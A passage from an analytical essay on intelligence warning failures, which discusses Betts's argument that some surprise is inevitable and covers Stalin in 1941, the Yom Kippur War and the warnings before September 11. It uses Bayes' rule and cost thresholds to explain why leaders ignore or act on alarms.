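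Leaders also have policies to defend. During the Vietnam War, the military agencies fighting it tended to be more optimistic about its progress than the CIA, and leaders who saw both assessments leaned towards the optimistic one. From 1967, the CIA and two other agencies in Washington estimated communist strength at about 600,000, while the American embassy and military command in Saigon insisted the number was 300,000. Kitchens thinks this unresolved dispute contributed to the surprise of the Tet offensive in January 1968, when nearly 70,000 soldiers attacked more than a hundred South Vietnamese cities and towns.

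Intelligence reports before Tet had mentioned many of these places as possible targets, but officials in Washington and Saigon dismissed the idea of an all-out offensive. They were also dealing with North Korea's seizure of the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* a week earlier. But Tet fits Betts's account only in part, because the analysts had not predicted that the attackers would concentrate on cities or that they could strike so many at once.

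It is not obvious what leaders should read more carefully, because a rule against relying too heavily on raw reports would encourage them to rely too heavily on finished analysis, and vice versa. A Senate committee complained in the 1970s that leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis, a habit that it thought had contributed to the intelligence failure in the Cyprus crisis of 1974. Betts observed in a footnote that the opposite habit largely caused the failure before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when people disregarded warning signs because the finished analysis made war look unlikely.

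Stephen Marrin, whose work Trujillo discusses, gives a less psychological explanation. Leaders usually make their own assessments of important issues, often from much the same facts as analysts, so analysts' reports largely duplicate conclusions the leaders have already reached. If so, a leader who sets a warning aside may have understood it and decided that something else mattered more.

It is odd for Betts to assign most failures to leaders if analysis and decision are so entangled that nobody can separate intelligence failure from policy failure. Perhaps the best reading is that leaders have the last chance to use a warning, and powers that analysts lack, such as ordering an alert or demanding a second opinion. Their mistakes therefore do more harm, though those mistakes may have begun elsewhere. A historian can also find the good report that a leader ignored more easily than the many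 poor ones that led him to ignore it.

### What "inevitable" means

Betts allows that marginal reforms may make error less likely, but he denies that they can eliminate it, because the remaining obstacles "will make some incidence of failure inevitable." He claims that some threats in a long series will get through, not that any particular attack was bound to succeed.

Suppose a government faces n serious threats, and has the same independent probability p of mishandling each one. Then:

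probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 50 threats and a 5% chance of mishandling each, the probability of at least one failure is about 92%, and the government should expect two or three. If a reform halves that chance to 2.5%, the expected number of failures also halves, but the probability of at least one is still about 72%. The reform would be a great success, yet the government would probably still suffer a disaster, so a later failure does not prove that a reform was useless.

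Betts has to assume that no reform can reduce p below some level well above zero. By the same formula, if a reform could bring p down to 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure among the 50 threats would be only about 5%, and "inevitable" would be the wrong word for any period that a government plans for. He supports this assumption by reviewing the remedies that people most often propose.

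### Six remedies and their costs

If leaders tend to dismiss threats, one correction is to make them assume the worst. Worst-case analysis reduces the risk of underestimating an enemy, but it is expensive, and officials who treat every threat as grave become less sensitive to the ones that are. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorism Risks and ’Timeless Problems’*, an interview about the attempted bombing of an American airliner in December 2009, describes this problem. The authorities had scraps of worrying information about many people besides the bomber, who looked like an obvious suspect in hindsight. Following up on all of them takes more staff and wastes much of their effort, and the public tires of the waste until another disaster happens.

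Under multiple advocacy, a leader deliberately hears competing views from people who hold them, which protects him against an adviser who presents only one option. Alexander George proposed the method in 1972, on the condition that the advocates were not too unequal in power, competence, information and bargaining skill. Betts replied that nobody can equalize most of these by design. He argued that doing so would strengthen bad arguments along with good ones and force a leader without expertise to choose between experts who disagreed, in which case the leader might well choose the one who agreed with him.

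Disagreement can also leave a leader with no assessment. In 1978 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah's power rested on his army and security services, while State Department analysts gave more weight to popular support and the economy. The agencies could not settle the question, and the National Intelligence Estimate on Iran never appeared.

Devil's advocacy means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not he believes the argument. It can expose a shared assumption that nobody has examined. But listeners can easily discount an objection when they know it is a colleague's job to make it, and they may then discount a sincere dissenter as well. The procedure can also give a weak position more respect than it deserves.

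Merging intelligence agencies or putting them under firmer central control makes it more likely that someone sees all the pieces together, as nobody did before Pearl Harbor, but it also removes rival analysts who might have caught a mistake. In his 2007 book *Enemies of Intelligence*, Betts argued that a country needs both centralized and decentralized intelligence but may not be able to have the advantages of both. A review by the Federation of American Scientists (2007) cites his example of how the advice changes. After September 11, the main recommendation was to share more information. A decade earlier, after the CIA officer Aldrich Ames turned out to be a Russian spy, overseers had wanted new restrictions on sharing it.

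Betts makes a sharper case against reorganization in a footnote to his 1978 article. He lists six proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war, including a special adviser to the prime minister, more independence for civilian intelligence and a central evaluation unit. Next to each, he gives its American equivalent, such as the Director of Central Intelligence, the CIA and the Office of National Estimates. The United States had tried all six arrangements, and its intelligence services had also failed to foresee the war.

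Incentives for analysts are meant to reduce carelessness and attract better people. Betts accepted one complaint about incentives, that promotion rules in the armed forces had penalized intelligence officers and led competent officers to avoid the work. The services had corrected this by the early 1970s, about 25 years after the congressional committee on Pearl Harbor asked for the change, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had not. But people who expect punishment for mistakes become cautious. Richard Posner, a federal judge, explained in the Los Angeles Times (2005) that an intelligence officer's career suffers if he takes a risk and it goes badly, while if it goes well, the agency improves gradually and he gets little credit. Posner thought that attacking the agencies for avoiding risk would make them avoid it more.

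The last remedy, which Betts calls "cognitive rehabilitation," is training people to notice their preconceptions. It might help a leader see that he is rejecting a report because it is unwelcome. But leaders seldom have the time or interest, and nobody can read ambiguous evidence without some preconceptions. Betts quotes Clausewitz on textbooks that tell soldiers to believe only reliable intelligence: "what is the use of such feeble maxims?" Betts's ideal was a Director of Central Intelligence who was both a fine analyst and a talented politician, and who could explain to a president why the agencies disagreed, but this would require an unusual director and a president willing to listen.

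Betts argues more convincingly against some of the six remedies than others. With consolidation and worst-case analysis, the same change produces both the benefit and the harm, so more of one does bring more of the other. His objection to training, mainly that busy people won't do it, is weaker because an impractical remedy may become practical. He also does not measure any of the effects, so his review makes it plausible that every remedy has drawbacks but does not show that they cancel the benefits.

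### Stalin and the German invasion of June 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with more than three million men. Stalin had been receiving warnings for months. The US State Department passed one to his ambassador in March, and Churchill sent another in April. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy with friends in the German embassy in Tokyo, reported that an attack was coming. Soviet frontier troops saw German reconnaissance aircraft cross the border. On 17 June Stalin received a report from an agent at German air force headquarters that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. He wrote an obscenity on it and dismissed the agent as a spreader of disinformation. The Germans attacked five days later and destroyed more than a thousand Soviet aircraft on the first day, many of them on the ground.

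Stalin disbelieved warnings of a German attack partly because he thought, reasonably, that Hitler would not start a war in the east while Britain was still fighting in the west. He also expected Germany to make demands before it attacked, which would give him time to bargain. And he distrusted the people warning him. Britain would gain enormously from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union, so Churchill had a motive to warn of an attack whether or not one was coming. In terms of the odds formula used for Pearl Harbor, Stalin treated Churchill's warning as about equally likely whether or not Germany planned to attack, so it hardly changed his mind.

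Stalin's subordinates reinforced what he believed. General Filipp Golikov headed military intelligence, and Stalin had had several of his recent predecessors shot. In March 1941 Golikov sent Stalin a report that described German invasion plans fairly well, but he concluded that reports of war that spring were disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence.

German deception gave Stalin innocent explanations for what his agents were seeing. German officials claimed that the divisions in the east were resting and training for the invasion of England, out of range of British bombers. They also encouraged rumours that Hitler was preparing an ultimatum. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), which Betts cites, that the deception made Stalin confident of the wrong answer more than it confused him. Wohlstetter's noise, by contrast, leaves people unsure. If Soviet intelligence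 had exposed the cover stories, Stalin would have needed another explanation for the troops, but he would still have had his argument about a war on two fronts.

Fear of provoking an attack was a separate obstacle, and it could have stopped Stalin from acting even if he had believed the warnings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country would lose 100 units in a surprise attack and 60 if its forces were prepared. A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance of war expects to lose 30 if he does nothing. If he thinks mobilizing would not change the chance of war, his expected loss falls to 18 and he should mobilize. But if he thinks mobilizing would alarm the enemy and raise the chance of war to 60%, his expected loss rises to 36 and he should wait. Two leaders who believe the same warning can therefore reasonably make opposite choices if they expect the enemy to react differently.

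Some of Stalin's behaviour looks more like this fear than like disbelief. That spring his government called up some 800,000 reservists under cover of training exercises and began moving armies west from the interior, so he evidently thought war was possible. But he forbade his forces to fire on German reconnaissance aircraft, and in mid-June he refused when his defence commissar and chief of staff asked to put the frontier troops on alert. The note of 17 June, though, looks like plain disbelief. His refusal to order an alert could fit either explanation, and he may not have separated the two in his own mind.

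More spies would have done little to make Stalin act on the warnings. Better analysis of German deception might have made the cover stories less convincing. If Stalin held back mainly because he feared provoking Germany, he needed protective steps that the Germans could not mistake for preparations to attack, such as dispersing and camouflaging his aircraft. An order to camouflage the airfields went out on 19 June 1941, too late for most of them.

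### When belief comes and action still lags

Betts returned to such cases in his 1980–81 article "Surprise Despite Warning." He noted that most major wars since 1939 had begun with surprise attacks. He thought scholars had concentrated too much on getting better warning, when the harder problem was getting leaders to respond to warnings that were already ample. He also criticized scholars for drawing their theories from single cases and for treating surprise as all or nothing when it comes in degrees.

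If surprise is a matter of degree, delay is important. An army might need seven days to get ready and receive its first good report 14 days before an attack. If its leaders take five days to believe the report and another four to agree on an order, the army has five days left, two fewer than it needs. Better collection might bring the report three days earlier, but early reports are usually vaguer, so the leaders may spend the extra days waiting for confirmation. They may also believe the report and then doubt it again after a reassuring message from the enemy's ambassador. Even a fully convinced leader may want to consult allies or make a last offer before giving an order that is hard to reverse.

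On the evening of 21 June 1941, after a German deserter had told Soviet troops that the attack would begin at dawn, Stalin agreed to a directive warning frontier commanders of a possible surprise attack on 22 or 23 June. It ordered them to full readiness but also told them not to respond to provocations. Moscow finished sending it at about half past midnight, and the Germans opened fire less than three hours later. Many units had not yet received the directive, and others were unsure whether shooting back would count as responding to a provocation. Short faced a similar problem in Hawaii later that year, when he had to work out how to prepare for war without alarming anyone.

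### Testing the thesis

Some warning failures are inevitable, but leaders can still be at fault for a particular one. Any leader in Stalin's place would have had to interpret ambiguous evidence about Germany and would probably have made some errors, but Stalin did not have to make honest reporting so dangerous for his intelligence chiefs. In Washington in 1941, nothing in human psychology prevented the War Department from answering Short's reply about sabotage. Betts insists that analysts can be wrong for the right reasons, so an inquiry should examine what a competent person could have done with the information available at the time.

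If the thesis means only that some failure will happen sooner or later, no run of good years can refute it, and it isn't very informative. The Federation of American Scientists complained that Betts uses "enemies of intelligence" to cover anything that limits intelligence, from the law to human memory. Nicholas Dujmovic (2007), in a review also called *Enemies of Intelligence* for the CIA's journal, answers that this misreads Betts, who sorts the enemies into foreign adversaries, organizational shortcomings, and limits inherent in people and in the work. Even so, almost any failure would seem to fit one of the three.

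A lecture from the Center for Homeland Defense and Security makes a bolder claim. It concedes that nobody can say which combination of weaknesses will help an attacker, but maintains that it is possible to predict when and why those weaknesses will matter. This claim would be easier to test because such predictions could turn out to be wrong.

Betts's claim that failures come mostly from decision-makers is also testable, and two later cases count against it. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate confidently asserted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The error was in the analysis itself, and according to The American Interest (2007), the episode made Betts rethink his approach to political pressure on analysts. Betts also called the main intelligence failure of September 11 "insufficient collection of unambiguous information," which is a failure to detect. Two cases can't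 refute a claim about what happens most often, but establishing it would require counting failures in a sample chosen without regard to how well known they are. Betts worked mainly from famous disasters, where the warnings that leaders ignored are the easiest thing to find.

Betts's thesis is compatible with a lower failure rate. According to War on the Rocks, a 2003 review by Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, found that American intelligence analysis had called events correctly about three times out of four. That figure could be four out of five without contradicting Betts. But the average can mislead. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every year that war was coming. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right more than 95% of the time but missed both world wars.

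Kitchens goes further than Betts, calling it illusory to believe that reorganizations will even lessen the chance of another Tet or Iran. Betts does not believe this, and his premises do not support it. He thinks that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures, but that careful, incremental changes are still worth making. In *Betts*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview, he suggested that it might take 50% more effort to improve the output of human intelligence by 5%, and that this could still be worthwhile. It would be if the extra 5% included the warning of a major attack.

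His own proposals are modest. He wants every major estimate to include the view of a generalist known for exceptional thinking, whose job would be to argue that the future might break with the past. This is close to devil's advocacy and has some of its weaknesses, though a person chosen for good judgment may be harder to dismiss than someone who argues the other side only because it is their turn. Dujmovic points out that Israel had already used a similar system.

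Betts also says that leaders should set priorities, learn what intelligence cannot do and stop making incompatible demands, such as wanting both a range of opinions and a single agreed line. He thinks intelligence officers should sometimes present bad news so forcefully that the policymaker cannot ignore it, which he calls "grabbing the lapels." An officer can probably do that only a few times before the policymaker starts to avoid him, so he has to choose which warnings justify it.

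## False alarms and the threshold for action

Most warnings are not followed by an attack, so an intelligence officer who can press a leader urgently only a few times has to ration them. Because attacks are rare, even a competent intelligence service can't warn of them without raising many false alarms. A leader who ignores a warning may therefore be acting reasonably, depending on how likely an attack is after a warning and how the burden of responding compares with the harm a response would prevent.

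### How likely an attack is after an alarm

The odds formula used for Pearl Harbor is one form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence arrives. For an attack A and a warning W, the rule is:

P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) / [P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A)]

Take an invented example. A country faces a 1% chance of attack in any month. Its intelligence service sounds the alarm in 90% of the months when an attack is coming, and in 10% of the months when none is. After an alarm, the probability of attack is:

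0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8.3%

Over 1,000 months, the country would face ten attacks, and the service would catch nine. In the other 990 months, it would raise 99 false alarms. Only nine of its 108 alarms would be true, so a minister who ignored every alarm would be right 11 times out of 12. The service is still doing its job well, because an attack is more than eight times as likely in a month with an alarm as in an average month.

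If the service caught every attack, the probability of an attack after an alarm would rise only to 9.2%. If it instead cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the probability would rise to about 48%. The false-alarm rate matters more because months without an attack far outnumber months with one.

### When a small probability is enough

An 8.3% chance of attack may still justify a response. Let p be the probability of attack, C the cost of acting, L the loss if the attack finds the country unprepared, and e the share of that loss that acting would avert. A government that does nothing expects to lose pL. If it acts, it pays C and expects to lose p(1 − e)L. Acting is therefore better when peL is greater than C, or:

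p > C / (eL)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which a protective step is worth its cost. Suppose C is 1 and L is 50. If acting averts half the loss, the threshold is 1/25, or 4%, and the alarm justifies a response. If acting averts only a fifth of the loss, the threshold rises to 1/10, or 10%, and the government should ignore the same alarm.

A warning is more useful to someone who can act on it effectively. A mayor with buses ready for an evacuation should act on a weak report that a dam may fail, while a mayor without buses could reasonably set it aside. A better response plan would let governments use the weak warnings they already get, though after a surprise they tend to ask for better warnings instead.

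Nobody can measure C and L this precisely for a war, but rough estimates are often enough. Grabo thought the Navy would probably have dispersed the fleet if someone had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor.

The way analysts are judged can discourage them from reporting small probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, criticize the popular idea that analysts should try to raise their "batting average." They imagine an analyst in 2012 who thinks it 60% likely that Syria's president will keep power that year. If she simply predicts that he will stay, she expects to score 0.6. If she reports both probabilities and earns points equal to the one she gave to the actual outcome, she expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52, so she scores better by hiding her doubt. In the invented example above,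 an analyst with this incentive would say "no attack" after every alarm, and her country would never mobilize.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of attention or belief that follows repeated alarms without an attack. It is partly rational. If a run of false alarms shows that the service's false-alarm rate is really 30%, the probability of attack after an alarm falls to 2.9%, and even the government with the better response should stop acting on alarms.

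But a run of false alarms often reveals very little. With the original rates, the chance that ten successive alarms are all false is about 42%, so a minister who stops listening after the tenth is reacting to a run he should have expected. Acting on all 108 alarms would cost the country 108 units and save it 225, though 99 of the mobilizations would look like mistakes. Those totals would take more than 80 years to accumulate. In a five-year term, a minister would see six or seven alarms and, more likely than not, no attack.

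People can also mistake accurate warnings for false alarms. Grabo recounts that Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from the deputy head of German military intelligence, who was informing the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. His warnings were correct when he gave them, but as one date after another passed without an attack, people came to disbelieve them, and neither the French nor the Dutch put their forces on alert for the attack of 10 May 1940. A cancelled date is weak evidence against a source who reports plans, because plans change. His knowledge of the earlier plans was better evidence of his reliability.

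### Israel's spring alert and its October assumptions

For Israel in 1973, C and L were both unusually high. Israel had taken the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and both countries wanted them back. In a 1996 study written at the US National Defense University, the Israeli colonel Moni Chorev explains that most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, while the Arab armies were mainly on active service. Israel's vital targets also lay close to its borders. Israel could not keep its units at full readiness for long, so its defence depended on calling up the reserves in time.

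In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war in a redeployment called Blue-White. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that war was coming. No attack came that month. Histories of the war usually put the cost of the alert at $10 million or more. The false alarm also reduced Elazar's credibility somewhat and increased Zeira's.

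When Syrian forces massed on the Golan that autumn, one of Zeira's senior officers again rated the risk of war as low and reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir that military intelligence had been right in May. Being right in May was poor evidence of skill, since the Foreign Office researcher who denied every year that war was coming had usually been right too.

Israeli intelligence also relied on "the Concept," which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep into Egypt. Shai's *Golda Meir* describes the second half of the Concept, that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Zeira watched Egypt's airfields for signs of the large opening air strike that Egyptian doctrine required. But Egypt had changed its plan and would send ground troops across the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft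 missiles. According to Chorev, Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted a political victory that didn't require defeating Israel's army.

The Concept kept the estimated probability of war low before any report came in, and Egypt worked to keep the reports from raising it much. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, the Egyptian army had rehearsed an invasion near the canal every year since the late 1960s, in an exercise called Tahrir, so troops massing there in October looked normal. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was calling up reservists for the exercise, and on 4 October it made known that it had released 20,000 of them. In terms of Bayes' rule, Egypt had deliberately raised P(W | no A), the chance of seeing these signs when no attack was coming.

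An Egyptian exercise would explain the troops on the canal but not the Syrian buildup. Syria had 850 tanks deployed forward on the Golan, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, up from two. King Hussein of Jordan had also come to see Meir in secret. The first Israeli newspaper accounts, in 1993, claimed that he had explicitly warned her that Syria and Egypt were about to attack, but Brookings' *Enigma* notes that people still dispute what he said.

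### The last day and a half

Israel's plans assumed more than 48 hours of warning, because Zeira had assured the general staff that he could provide enough time for an orderly call-up. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the war for the government, found no grounds for such a guarantee. Chorev adds that nobody outside the intelligence services could check it. The promise made waiting seem safe, because if a clear warning was certain to come in time, there was no reason to pay for a mobilization on a doubtful one.

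By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in military intelligence thought war highly likely or certain. Ministers and generals saw only the agency's agreed estimate, which was still that war was unlikely. Elazar nevertheless put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, and Dayan approved the highest level of alert for the regular forces, but they did not call up the reserves. Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, recalled that leaders feared full mobilization would cause escalation and still believed the Arabs were holding a large exercise. In *Interlude Complacent Alert*, Harkabi writes that the army proposed mobilizing its reserves too late.

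On the morning of 6 October it was clear that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and Israel began a partial call-up. The attack came at 1:50 p.m., so the reserves had a few hours to mobilize instead of two days.

*Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, an article from the Israeli security institute INSS, credits Elazar with a clear approach to managing risk. Without waiting to be sure, he took a modest precaution against a danger that his intelligence chief called very unlikely. But he and Dayan misjudged the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold the lines until the reserves arrived.

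The threshold formula shows how much damage this kind of mistake can do. A government with several possible responses should compare each one with the next less costly one. In the invented country, L is 50, and full mobilization costs 1 and averts half the loss. The country could also put its regular forces on alert, which costs 0.1 and averts a tenth of the loss.

| Choice | Extra cost | Extra loss averted | Threshold |
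|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, compared with doing nothing | 0.1 | 5 | 2% |
| Full mobilization, compared with the alert | 0.9 | 20 | 4.5% |

After an alarm that puts the chance of attack at 8.3%, the country should mobilize fully. But if its leaders wrongly believe that the alert alone would avert 40% of the loss, they will think mobilization would avert only another 10%, or 5 units. This raises their threshold for mobilizing to 0.9/5, or 18%, so they stop at the alert. They could estimate the enemy correctly and still not call up the reserves because they had overestimated their own army.

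Israeli leaders were confident in their army. Dayan had said that summer that the overall balance of power prevented an immediate renewal of the war. Chorev attributes the delay in further preparations largely to the belief that Israel could absorb an Arab attack without excessive losses.

### When a good response discredits the warning

Elazar had taken a warning seriously in the spring, and this apparently counted against him in the autumn. Egypt may never have meant to attack in May, or it may have held off because it saw that Israel was ready. Israel would have seen a quiet border in either case, so the quiet did not prove the warning wrong.

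The political scientist Michael Handel summed up his pessimistic conclusions about preventing surprise in five paradoxes. One of them, which Shlaim also noted, is that a successful response can make a true warning look false, because an attacker who has lost surprise may call off his plans.

Mobilizing can deter an attack and so make a true warning look false in the record that people use to judge whether warnings are reliable. In the invented example, nine alarms out of 108 are true. Suppose the country mobilizes each time and the enemy cancels five of the nine attacks in response. The record will then contain four attacks after 108 alarms, or 3.7%, just below the 4% threshold. A careful official who consulted it would conclude that the alarms were not worth acting on, and the country would stop mobilizing even though doing so had prevented five attacks.

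The paradox also affects the scholarly evidence. Gat (2024) claims in *Strategic Surprise* that every attempt at surprise in the 20th century succeeded. If attackers tend to cancel when they lose surprise, this count would miss many failed attempts.

The paradox is easy to abuse, since anyone can claim that a false alarm prevented an attack. Only evidence from the other side, such as orders that were issued and then withdrawn, can show whether it did, and that evidence usually turns up too late to help. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977) advised countries as exposed as Israel to mobilize when in doubt, even at very high cost. He also urged armies not to relax during frequent mobilizations and to draw up detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones. One criterion was whether more than one enemy country was mobilizing at the same time, as Egypt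 and Syria were in October 1973.

### Waiting to be sure

Leaders who want to avoid false alarms often wait for a warning that leaves no doubt, which American military doctrine calls unambiguous warning. The defence researcher Regan Copple argues against the idea in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. She sat in on a planning session where an officer proposed defining the term. Everyone agreed, but after more than 90 minutes of increasingly bitter argument they were further from a definition than when they began. Copple mainly objects to treating unambiguous warning as certainty and to plans that cannot start without it. She wants the armed forces to plan on ambiguous warning instead, based on the adversary's posture and readiness for war.

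The formula supports her criticism. A leader who insists on certainty has set his threshold near 100%, which makes sense only if responding costs about as much as the harm it would prevent. Most protective steps cost far less. Certainty also tends to come late, when less time remains to respond and e is smaller, so the threshold may rise while the leader waits for the probability to reach it.

Her remedy is harder to apply than she suggests. An Israeli plan to call up the reserves whenever Egyptian forces were in a position to attack would have set off a mobilization during every Tahrir exercise, and the government would soon have dropped it. Ambiguous warning can work as a trigger for steps that a country can afford to repeat, but for expensive steps, somebody still has to decide how much ambiguity is acceptable.

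Blum and Paté-Cornell use a model of Pearl Harbor to try to calculate when to issue an alert. Their imaginary analyst tracks Japan's carriers in half-day steps from 27 November 1941, on a map of the Pacific divided into triangles. She treats each half-day of radio silence as evidence of where the carriers are, because they are more likely to be silent in some places than in others. At each step she compares the expected loss from an alert now with the expected loss from waiting for more evidence, allowing for the two days the fleet in Hawaii would need to respond.

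She begins with a 9.5% chance that the carriers' next target is Oahu and an 85.5% chance that it is Manila Bay. The model issues an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the real attack, although even on 6 December it gives only about a 2.5% chance of an attack there within a week.

It does so because of the costs that Blum and Paté-Cornell chose. They set the loss from a successful strike on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert at 0.00001. If a timely alert averts the whole loss, an alert is justified once the probability of a strike exceeds one in 100,000, so almost any suspicion is enough. They found no record of how officials at the time weighed these costs, and they acknowledge that only their own "sense of history" supports the figures and that the result depends strongly on them. The model is therefore weak evidence that a reasonable officer would have ordered an alert on that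 date.

The model also assumes that war will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption was reasonable for the Pacific in late 1941 but would have been a poor one for Israel in May 1973. The model leaves out the cry-wolf effect, because the analyst's audience keeps listening to her however many premature alerts she issues.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the probability of attack as fixed, but a response can change it, as Stalin may have feared in 1941. If acting changes the probability from p to q, a government should act when:

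C + q(1 − e)L < pL

With the earlier numbers, doing nothing after an alarm has an expected loss of 4.2 units. Acting has an expected loss of about 5.2 units if it provokes the enemy and doubles the chance of attack, but about 2.0 if it deters the enemy and halves the chance. Whether acting provokes or deters the enemy matters more here than a small error in p, and analysts can infer little about it from intelligence on troop movements.

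Bayes' rule works well if future false alarms resemble past ones, but an enemy who knows what his opponent watches can manufacture false alarms. He can hold exercises, leak attack dates and let them pass, or publicly send his reservists home, and this deception works better the more carefully the defender has learned from experience.

An enemy can also exploit the defender's confidence. Another of Handel's paradoxes is that the riskier an attack looks, the less likely the victim thinks it is, which makes it less risky. *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*, in Military Strategy Magazine, applies this paradox to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier and dismissed it as unrealistic. The article argues that officials judged the plan by asking how Hamas would fare against an alert Israeli army. In the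 terms used here, they estimated the loss from an attack as if they had already responded to the warning, then used that low estimate to decide that no response was needed.

Finally, the formula covers the consequences for a country, but its leaders also face personal consequences. According to Project Syndicate's *Did Hezbollah Win*, Meir, Dayan, Elazar and the intelligence chief were all discredited after the 1973 war and soon replaced. Fear of that should make leaders quick to act, but they also faced blame for acting first. On the morning of 6 October, Elazar proposed a pre-emptive air strike, and Meir and Dayan refused because of the diplomatic risk. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had asked Israel not to strike first. Although Israel did not strike first, the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, wondered aloud whether its claim to be under attack was a cover story, according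 to a Department of Defense history.

Let F be the blame for a false alarm and M the blame for failing to act before an attack, in the same units as C and L. The leader's own threshold is then:

p > (C + F) / (eL + M + F)

With C at 1 and eL at 25, a leader who fears only the blame for a false alarm, at 5 units, has a threshold of 6/30, or 20%. A leader who fears only the blame for a missed attack, at 25 units, has a threshold of 1/50, or 2%. If an alarm puts the probability of attack at 8.3%, the second leader would act and the first would not, even with the same evidence and the same army.

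Analysts and leaders may differ in this way too. An analyst who doesn't pay for mobilizations, but whom an inquiry will blame for silence, has reason to warn early and often. A leader who knows this has reason to discount the warnings. Blum and Paté-Cornell avoid this problem by assuming that both have the same preferences. Stein (2024), writing about the Hamas attack, argues that leaders' political priorities can override even an estimate that war is highly probable. If so, an estimate above the threshold would not be enough to prompt action, because the leader would be weighing political priorities that the analyst had left out.

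## Warnings without an owner before September 11

The threshold formula assumes that one person decides whether to act. In the summer of 2001, nobody in the US government had that role for attacks at home. Most of the officials who needed the general warning about al Qaeda received it, and they did a great deal in response abroad but very little inside the United States. A few officials also had specific leads on people connected with the plot, but nobody was responsible for following those leads to the end.

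### The alarm abroad

Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, the President's Daily Brief carried more than 40 items about Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda. The brief is a set of six to eight short articles that the CIA prepares for the president and a handful of senior officials. In May, Cofer Black, who ran the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, rated the threat seven out of ten, compared with eight during the millennium alert of December 1999. On 28 June, Richard Clarke, the counterterrorism coordinator at the National Security Council (NSC), told the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that a major attack was likely in July.

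American officials overseas had procedures for such an alarm. They closed an embassy, moved a fleet, raised the protection level for troops in six countries to its highest setting, and kept emergency teams ready to leave on four hours' notice. The CIA told its station chiefs to share what they knew with their host governments and to press for immediate action against al Qaeda cells. Foreign police detained several suspects, and the 9/11 Commission thought the arrests might have averted attacks on two or three US embassies. The summer's threat reports may not have concerned the September plot, so these measures may have been aimed at other attacks.

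Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, questioned the reports, and some officials wondered whether bin Laden was only studying how the Americans reacted. The Fourth of July passed quietly, and later that month new reports suggested that al Qaeda had delayed its plans for perhaps two months. The cry-wolf effect often begins this way, but Clarke's interagency committee, the Counterterrorism Security Group, kept the alert in force, and Clarke urged Rice to keep readiness high through August. Disbelief among senior officials therefore explains rather little of what happened next.

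### The alarm at home

On 5 July Clarke met officials from the FBI, the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and Customs. The CIA briefed them, mostly on threats overseas. Nobody asked how their agencies planned to respond, or told them what the White House expected them to do.

Attendees recalled that they were told not to pass on what they had heard, which they took to mean that they could brief their superiors but not send advisories to the field. An NSC official remembered that they were asked to take the information back to their agencies and "do what you can" with it, within the rules on secrecy. The INS representative asked for a summary that she could give to field offices but never received one.

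The meeting apparently led to another on 9 July, when the committee on federal building security brought together 37 officials from 27 agencies and organizations. The briefers told them to "exercise extreme vigilance" and left each agency to decide whether it needed more protection.

The FBI's notices that summer were similar. On 2 July it asked police forces and federal agencies to be vigilant but named no steps for them to take. On 19 July Thomas Pickard, the acting director, told the heads of the field offices to have their evidence response teams ready in case of an attack, but he did not ask them to find out whether anyone was planning one.

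Rice believed the FBI had told all 56 of its field offices to watch suspected terrorists more closely and to question informants. An NSC staff paper recorded such an order in late June. The only message the FBI could find, dated 13 April, asked for information on Sunni extremists but did not order surveillance or mention a threat inside the United States. As in 1941, people in the field were not doing what officials in Washington thought they had ordered, and nobody had checked.

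When the 9/11 Commission later spoke to FBI agents around the country, it found little evidence that the alarm had reached anyone outside the New York office. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, another chapter of the Commission's report, describes an FBI structure that helps explain this. The New York office ran every bin Laden case, and other offices were reluctant to work on cases that they did not control and would get no credit for. The head of each office could largely set its priorities, and the FBI judged performance by counting arrests and convictions, which counterterrorism work seldom produced.

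Attorney General John Ashcroft headed the department that contained both the FBI and the INS. He said he asked Pickard whether there was intelligence about attacks inside the United States, and that Pickard said no. Pickard recalled saying that the reports concerned targets overseas but that he could not promise there would be no attack at home. Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what it needed to do, which he later acknowledged was a dangerous assumption. Pickard also claimed that Ashcroft told him he did not want to hear about the threats anymore, which Ashcroft denied.

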